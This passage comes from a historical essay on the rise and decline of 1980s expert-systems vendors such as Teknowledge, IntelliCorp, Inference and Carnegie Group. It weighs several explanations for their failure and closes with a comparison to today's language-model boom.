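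The shells did little to help with this. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, suggested at the Computer History Museum meeting that the vendors' tools had not addressed the biggest part of the job. Feigenbaum agreed: "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Doug Lenat, who had sat on Inference's advisory board and loved ART, said that customers generally began by turning off its advanced features because they did not understand them, and that the remaining features were not quite enough to make the work worthwhile. He thought the vendors should first have built expert systems that helped people build expert systems.

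Even if the team got through all this and built a program that gave good advice, it still ran on a Lisp machine, often with no link to the company's records. IntelliCorp did not announce a connection between KEE and ordinary databases until 1987, more than three years after the product's launch.

Customers also needed people to maintain the program. Hayes-Roth estimated that there were 2,000 Lisp or Prolog programmers in the country. Herb Schorr, responsible for AI at IBM, recalled at the Computer History Museum that Texas Instruments had proposed selling him Explorers. He asked for figures showing that they outperformed a Sun workstation, and nobody could supply any. In any case, he said, "I had Cobol programmers." Cobol was the standard language of business computing, and if IBM was short of people who knew Lisp, an ordinary bank or manufacturer was unlikely to have many.

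Schlumberger had similar trouble with the Dipmeter Advisor, its program for interpreting measurements from oil wells. The developers liked their Lisp workstations very much. But the company worked in about 150 countries, and most of its offices had nobody who could support such a machine. According to Smith, the program reached large numbers of users only after programmers rewrote it in a more common language.

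NASA's Johnson Space Center was Inference's first customer and used ART in software for controlling the space shuttle's ascent and descent. NASA wanted to install the system in Mission Control, but it needed a PC version, and ART ran on a Lisp machine. It therefore wrote its own program, CLIPS, which copied ART's rule language and the way its inference engine worked, and let others have it cheaply. Williams, whom Phillips interviewed, stressed the problem with the machines. Allen remembered that NASA also did not want to spend more money on ART.

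Inference did not sue. It built a new product on the CLIPS code, for PCs and Unix workstations, in about 1988 by Allen's account. The episode suggests that the inference engine was a weak basis for a business, since a capable customer like NASA could reproduce it more easily than it could copy a specialist's knowledge.

### Keeping the rules up to date

A program in daily use also needed constant maintenance. Suppose the bank in the earlier example decides to accept applicants after one year in a job instead of two. Changing Rule 2 takes a minute, but it also changes which loans Rule 1 approves, so someone has to rerun old cases and look for mistakes. This is easy with three rules, but with 500 the person making the change has to know which rules depend on which, and the original knowledge engineer may have left.

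Paul Harmon, who published a newsletter about expert systems, told the Computer History Museum that human specialists keep learning, so a knowledge base that nobody maintained would be out of date within a year or two. So a company that budgeted for a six-month prototype was committing itself to paying skilled people to maintain it for as long as the company used the system.

Hayes-Roth cites Digital's report that it saved $10 million a year with XCON, the program that checked orders for its computers. But the rules for fitting a computer together depended on the parts in the catalogue. A new processor, cabinet or cable could require new rules and make old ones wrong, so Digital had to keep revising XCON for as long as it brought out new products.

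Digital was unusually well placed to do this. XCON's creator, John McDermott, had strong ties with the company, and Digital's own staff already worked with OPS5, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon. Most shell buyers had neither advantage. John Sviokla studied XCON and two other working systems for a 1986 Harvard doctoral thesis, which Phillips summarises. He found that expert systems could give a company a competitive advantage, but called them "high-risk, high-technology ventures which create management problems".

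Monash recalls on Software Memories that any product could handle tens of rules and a good one hundreds, but thousands were a real test. Few systems became that large. A customer could therefore learn little from a 50-rule prototype about how the same shell would perform if the project succeeded and kept growing.

### From Lisp to C

At the end of 1985 Teknowledge announced that it would stop supporting Lisp and Prolog and switch to C, a language that ran on almost every kind of computer. According to Phillips, who cites page 334 of Newquist, it was the first major expert-systems company to do so, and the decision upset much of the AI community. Elsewhere in her thesis she lists Teknowledge among the companies that suffered because they changed too late, which is hard to reconcile with its being the first. Her example of a company that did better by using a standard language from the start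 is Neuron Data, which shipped its first product in 1986, after Teknowledge's announcement.

The attachment to Lisp was partly snobbery, but it also had a practical basis. Lisp machines made errors much easier to find because the hardware labelled every item in memory with its type, such as a whole number or a decimal. Several veterans at the Computer History Museum meeting still thought that nobody had built a better programming environment. Lenat's group kept its Lisp machines until PCs were, by his estimate, 50,000 times faster.

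These advantages helped developers, but customers wanted programs that ran on the computers they already owned and that their own staff could repair. Brian McCune's company, Advanced Decision Systems, had written its document-search program in Lisp. McCune said no client wanted software in Lisp, because clients immediately asked how they would maintain it. His programmers rewrote the program in C, which also made it much faster.

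Moving to C therefore removed an obstacle for Teknowledge, but it did not make the customers' knowledge easier to collect. Collecting it is the main reason the company was earning twice as much from services as from software in late 1985. The low price of M.1 made the imbalance worse. At the salaries Feigenbaum quoted, a senior knowledge engineer cost about as much per year as six or seven copies of M.1, and Teknowledge had to charge its clients more than that to make a profit. A single consulting project could easily bring in more than a series of software sales.

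Carnegie Group depended on such work even more. Custom software, much of it for its large corporate shareholders, produced 90% of its revenue in 1986. Each shareholder wanted something different, which made it hard to develop a product for other customers. IntelliCorp at first earned most of its expert-systems revenue from KEE itself, but Friedland told the Computer History Museum that consulting and other services overtook it over the years. He thought only an unintelligent customer would have bought KEE without help.

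## 1987 to 1998: losses, mergers and rival explanations

The four vendors did not all fail at once. Teknowledge was in serious trouble by 1988, but IntelliCorp still made a profit in 1989, and Carnegie Group made its first profit only around 1990.

### Teknowledge and the $99 rival

Paperback Software of Berkeley released a PC shell called VP-Expert for $99, about 1/120 of the price of Teknowledge's M.1. Edward Feigenbaum told a Computer History Museum session that the cheap program did "the same thing". He blamed the hubris of the early vendors, who had believed their software was hard to duplicate. He thought Teknowledge could have licensed EMYCIN from Stanford instead of spending a million dollars developing its own package.

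Teknowledge sued Paperback over VP-Expert, which it thought was too similar to its own products (Phillips, citing Newquist, pp. 365–366). Phillips does not give the outcome. The spreadsheet company Lotus was also suing Paperback over a different product, and Paperback eventually closed.

That came too late to help Teknowledge. Early in 1990 the newsletter editor Paul Harmon reported in *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990) that VP-Expert had sold about 60,000 copies, roughly half of them in 1989. Many of the buyers were schools. The list price had risen to $249, though dealers often charged much less. Even at full price, 30,000 copies would have brought in only $7.5 million, as much as about 620 copies of M.1, so a basic shell had become a poor product for any company with Teknowledge's costs.

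Teknowledge laid off staff, hired a chief executive from its shareholder FMC and sold its federal systems division for $1.5 million. In 1988 it lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million. Around the end of that year it merged with American Cimflex, which sold computer systems to manufacturers and also had financial problems. The combined company kept losing money (Phillips, citing Newquist, pp. 367, 380–389).

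Some of Teknowledge's consulting work was very good. Denny Brown told the Computer History Museum about a program that checked General Motors dealers' books for fraud and mismanagement. During its development, one bankruptcy cost the client $8 million. The client then ran the unfinished program on the old accounts, and it found the problem in records from about a year before the bankruptcy. Brown also said an audit of a Procter and Gamble project showed a return of twice the cost within two years. But both clients were connected with Teknowledge's shareholders, and Brown said building such systems took Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI.

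### IntelliCorp's failed sale

IntelliCorp earned almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989 but made no further profit in the period Phillips covers. In 1990 it bought the maker of KAPPA, a newer programming tool, and began to play down KEE. The change annoyed its Lisp programmers and confused its customers, who stopped buying.

In August 1991 IntelliCorp's chief executive, Tom Kehler, agreed to sell the company to KnowledgeWare, another software firm, for $34 million. The price was about one and a half times IntelliCorp's 1989 revenue, whereas investors in late 1985 had paid about ten times revenue. In November KnowledgeWare announced an unexpected quarterly loss and the deal collapsed. Kehler stepped down, his successor left in October 1992, and the finance chief took over and concentrated on KAPPA (Phillips, citing Newquist, pp. 421–423 and 435).

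IntelliCorp was for sale because its customers had already stopped buying. KnowledgeWare's loss came at an unlucky time, but the failed deal probably worsened IntelliCorp's decline rather than causing it.

### Inference and Carnegie Group

Inference made its consultants a separate business unit in 1988, and until 1990 they brought in most of the company's revenue and all of its profit. In 1990 a research group in the unit began to work on case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past problems and reuses their solutions. Customer-service departments were interested, so Inference built a program that helped call-centre staff answer questions. Phillips calls the program "DBRexpress", but the contents list of a Computer History Museum session gives "CBR Express", which is surely right, since CBR stands for case-based reasoning.

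The program was easy to install and maintain and had an obvious buyer. Inference also tried to make a new general-purpose tool as powerful as ART and much easier to use, but the tool did not sell. In 1995 the call-centre business went public under the Inference name, and Chuck Williams took ART and the remaining business into a new company, Brightware. Phillips's account of these years comes mostly from Williams, who had an interest in how they were portrayed.

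Carnegie Group had still not made a profit by 1989. Its founding chief executive had resigned in 1987, and Dennis Yablonsky, who had run another software company, replaced him later that year. By April 1992 the company had been profitable for eight quarters and employed 175 people. That year it lost its defence business, which was 40% of revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. It recovered and raised $11.1 million in a 1995 share offering at $8 a share. Then in 1996 a telecommunications client cancelled a contract worth 30% of revenue, and the shares fell as low as $1.75. Logica, a British firm, bought the company in 1998 for $35 million.

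The 1994 edition of Newquist's book cannot cover the 1995 offerings or anything later. The table gives the last event for which Phillips cites the book for each vendor, and for two vendors that event is much earlier. Three of the four final dates come from Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), a paper comparing the expert-systems boom with the present one.

| Vendor | Last event cited to Newquist | Main sources after that | End |
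|---|---|---|---|
| Teknowledge | Losses after the 1988 merger | Company website, Senator | Closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| IntelliCorp | Change of chief executive, 1992 | Company's 1998 annual report, Senator | Sold its assets in 2019 |
| Inference | American Express prototype | Williams's interview with Phillips, Senator | Another company bought it in 1999 |
| Carnegie Group | Events of 1987 | Harvard case study and press reports, via Phillips | Logica bought it in 1998 |

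### What customers were doing in 1990

Harmon's 1990 review is much more positive about the users than the vendors. He thought the market was in its best shape for three years, although over that period some tool vendors had closed and others were rewriting their products to survive. In the Cutter Information Corp. newsletter, he estimated that several hundred medium-sized to large expert systems were in use, along with several thousand smaller ones for jobs such as troubleshooting equipment. Phillips's judgement that very few systems were ever used therefore seems too harsh, at least for small ones.

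Sales of tools were still growing. Harmon estimated that shells for workstations and the more expensive PC shells brought in $23.5 million in 1988 and about $30 million in 1989, while mainframe shells went from $11 million to $22 million. The combined total rose about 50% in one year. He warned that no specific number was likely to be correct. He also had some reason to sound cheerful, because his readers worked with expert systems. But he admitted that sales had fallen well short of his forecasts. He had expected 400 sales of mainframe shells in 1989 and counted about 237.

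Aion and AI Corp did well because their shells ran on IBM mainframes, which many large companies already used. Customers could buy one mainframe copy and then many compatible PC copies for their developers. The Lisp vendors had mostly sold to research departments. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he wanted Shell to move IntelliCorp's software from its research group to its main computers, but the manager in charge of those computers thought he was crazy to suggest installing Lisp.

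Even the mainframe vendors did not stay independent for long. AI Corp went public in June 1990, valued at $80 million. It merged with Aion in 1992, and the combined company became part of Platinum Technology in 1995.

Harmon predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be better still. By 2018 he had changed his mind, and told the museum's meeting that there had never been enough demand for large expert systems. Banks and government agencies later bought "business rules" software, supplied by several old expert-systems vendors, which applied procedures already written in the buyers' manuals. This removed the most expensive part of the work, which was interviewing specialists. Doug Lenat and Peter Friedland disagreed with Harmon that the market was too small, but both had founded companies that depended on it.

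### Were the managers to blame?

Newquist put "ego" and "greed" in his subtitle, and by Moravec's account he had little respect for the academics who ran the first companies. Feigenbaum agreed that management was a problem. He said AI was too obscure in the early 1980s to attract first-rate managers, and that he had been rushed into choosing the wrong chief executive for Teknowledge. Brad Allen of Inference thought a company's ability to attract talent depended on how lucrative its business was, which would make weak management partly a result of weak sales.

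Palladian Software is a useful test because its founder, Phil Cooper, had business experience. He had sold a software company before going to MIT's business school, where he wrote a master's thesis on commercial AI that became Palladian's business plan. He raised more than $20 million from leading venture capitalists, but annual revenue probably never passed $3 million. Cooper resigned in August 1987, and the company closed in May 1989 (Phillips, citing Newquist in part, pp. 313–320 and 350–355).

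Database companies are another problem for this explanation. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, points out in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, that they too were startups with close ties to universities, and they thrived, so academic founders were not enough to make a software company fail. At the museum's meeting, Brian McCune suggested a simpler difference, that databases replaced systems every company already had. An expert system usually replaced nothing, so the vendor had to persuade the customer that it needed one.

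### Tools, applications and consulting

Customers needed a great deal of consulting to use the shells, so Phillips thinks the vendors should have sold complete programs for particular industries instead. Palladian did this and still failed. Its Financial Advisor, released in 1985 for $95,000, used the knowledge of MIT business professors to judge proposed investments. Its Operations Advisor, for planning manufacturing, cost $136,000 in 1987. Later that year Carnegie Group bought the whole product for $30,000, less than a quarter of the price of one copy.

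Cooper blamed the price and his dependence on Lisp and Symbolics machines. Phillips suspects that the professors' knowledge was too academic. Both may be right, but either way her advice to sell applications works only if the program runs on the customer's computers and contains knowledge the customer wants.

Peter Hart's company Syntelligence met both conditions. Its programs assessed risks for banks and insurers on ordinary IBM mainframes, using rules drawn from the customers' own best specialists. Hart told the Computer History Museum that the company charged $1 million to $3 million for a first licence and was profitable by the late 1980s. In January 1990 it had enough cash to last a year without a sale. It sold nothing for the next year because a recession had hit banks and insurers especially hard, and Hart closed it in early 1991. He insisted that AI's reputation had nothing to do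 with the failure. That is plausible, though the price may also have hurt sales, since a cheaper product would not have needed a chief executive's approval.

Neuron Data did almost the opposite of what Phillips recommends, and survived. It sold a general tool, Nexpert, and avoided consulting as much as it could. Alain Rappaport, a co-founder, recalled that the company started with about $250,000 of venture capital, charged around $2,500 a copy and became profitable very quickly. Nexpert was written in C and ran first on the Macintosh, then soon on PCs and workstations. The company eventually had more than ten thousand licensees (Phillips, citing Newquist, p. 442). It went public in 2000, just as the technology market crashed, and the German company Brokat bought it soon afterwards.

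C alone does not explain Neuron Data's success, since Teknowledge had also moved to C early and lost $10 million three years later. Neuron Data also had a low price, a graphical display and little investor money to repay, and we cannot tell from its success which of these factors mattered most. Its customers did not necessarily succeed too. John Price, a former marketing director, told Phillips that people built "cool" applications but never deployed any. He was exaggerating, because the US Treasury's financial-crimes agency used Nexpert in a system for detecting money laundering. Rappaport said the agency put the return at over a billion dollars.

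### Cheap computers and public money

Moravec's explanation in *The Great 1980s AI Bubble* is mostly technical. Cheap workstations began to run Lisp as well as Lisp machines did, PCs followed a few years later, and customers found they could build their own systems for less. This explains the fall of Symbolics very well. It is less convincing for the software vendors. Cheaper hardware should have helped them, since a customer who no longer needed a $100,000 machine had more to spend on KEE.

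Cheap computers hurt the vendors by letting in cheap competitors and making it easier for customers to do without a vendor. At DuPont, Ed Mahler bought inexpensive PC shells and taught research chemists to write their own rules. Feigenbaum said this worked well, though the chemists had doctorates and were recording their own knowledge, so nobody had to interview them. He also remembered that some Oracle employees at one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s had concluded by the afternoon coffee break that they could put the same rule processing inside their database. The vendors had little left to sell such customers except their skill in building difficult systems.

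Haigh stresses the role of public money, which he thinks inflated a bubble that could not last once most customers had failed to build the skills to use the software. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Feigenbaum put the cost of maintaining XCON, Digital's order-checking program, at $2.7 million a year in 1987. Digital said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, so the maintenance was worth paying for, but few other companies had an application that valuable.

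The timing fits Haigh's account fairly well. Williams told Phillips that many AI firms got into trouble in early 1987, when the government's interest waned, and DARPA abandoned its project for a self-driving military vehicle at the end of that year. Phillips argues that Inference survived partly because it had been forced to find private customers. But Inference also worked for NASA, DARPA and the Air Force, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp both outlasted Inference. Carnegie Group, which lost 40% of its revenue when its defence work ended, is better evidence that depending on the Pentagon was dangerous. Its later trouble with a telecommunications client suggests that relying on any one large customer was risky.

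### Comparison with the language-model boom

Ted Senator, who according to Rappaport built the money-laundering system, says expert systems also disappointed because they often dealt with only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, for instance, so even a program that diagnoses perfectly saves the doctor little work.

Senator compares the 1980s boom with the one in large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. Both quickly attracted money and researchers, relied on special hardware, and generated excitement that ran ahead of careful analysis. He cites an MIT project's finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, funding collapses, as it did for expert systems. In realism, the boom slowly deflates until people understand what the technology is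 good for. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He hopes for realism but does not rule out an explosion.

He also describes large differences. Language models learn from text, so nobody has to interview specialists and write rules, although what the models learn may be wrong and is very hard to inspect. The hardware comes from some of the world's richest companies and works with other computers. Estimates put investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate AI investment at more than $252 billion in 2024. Even if the 1985 figure is tripled for inflation, the 2024 figure is more than 80 times as large, though the two estimates may not count the same things.

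Senator described the current state of AI in about September 2025, and parts of his description are already out of date. He wrote that significant applications were "beginning to appear" and that the release of GPT-5 had increased scepticism about simply building larger models. By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The failure of many pilots in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to demand, and the expert-systems vendors never had a comparable market.

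A vendor's revenue does not show how much its customers gain, as IntelliCorp's $4 million licence to Sperry showed in 1985. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". People could therefore still become disillusioned with AI, but this would be harder than it was with expert systems, which never had nearly as many regular users.
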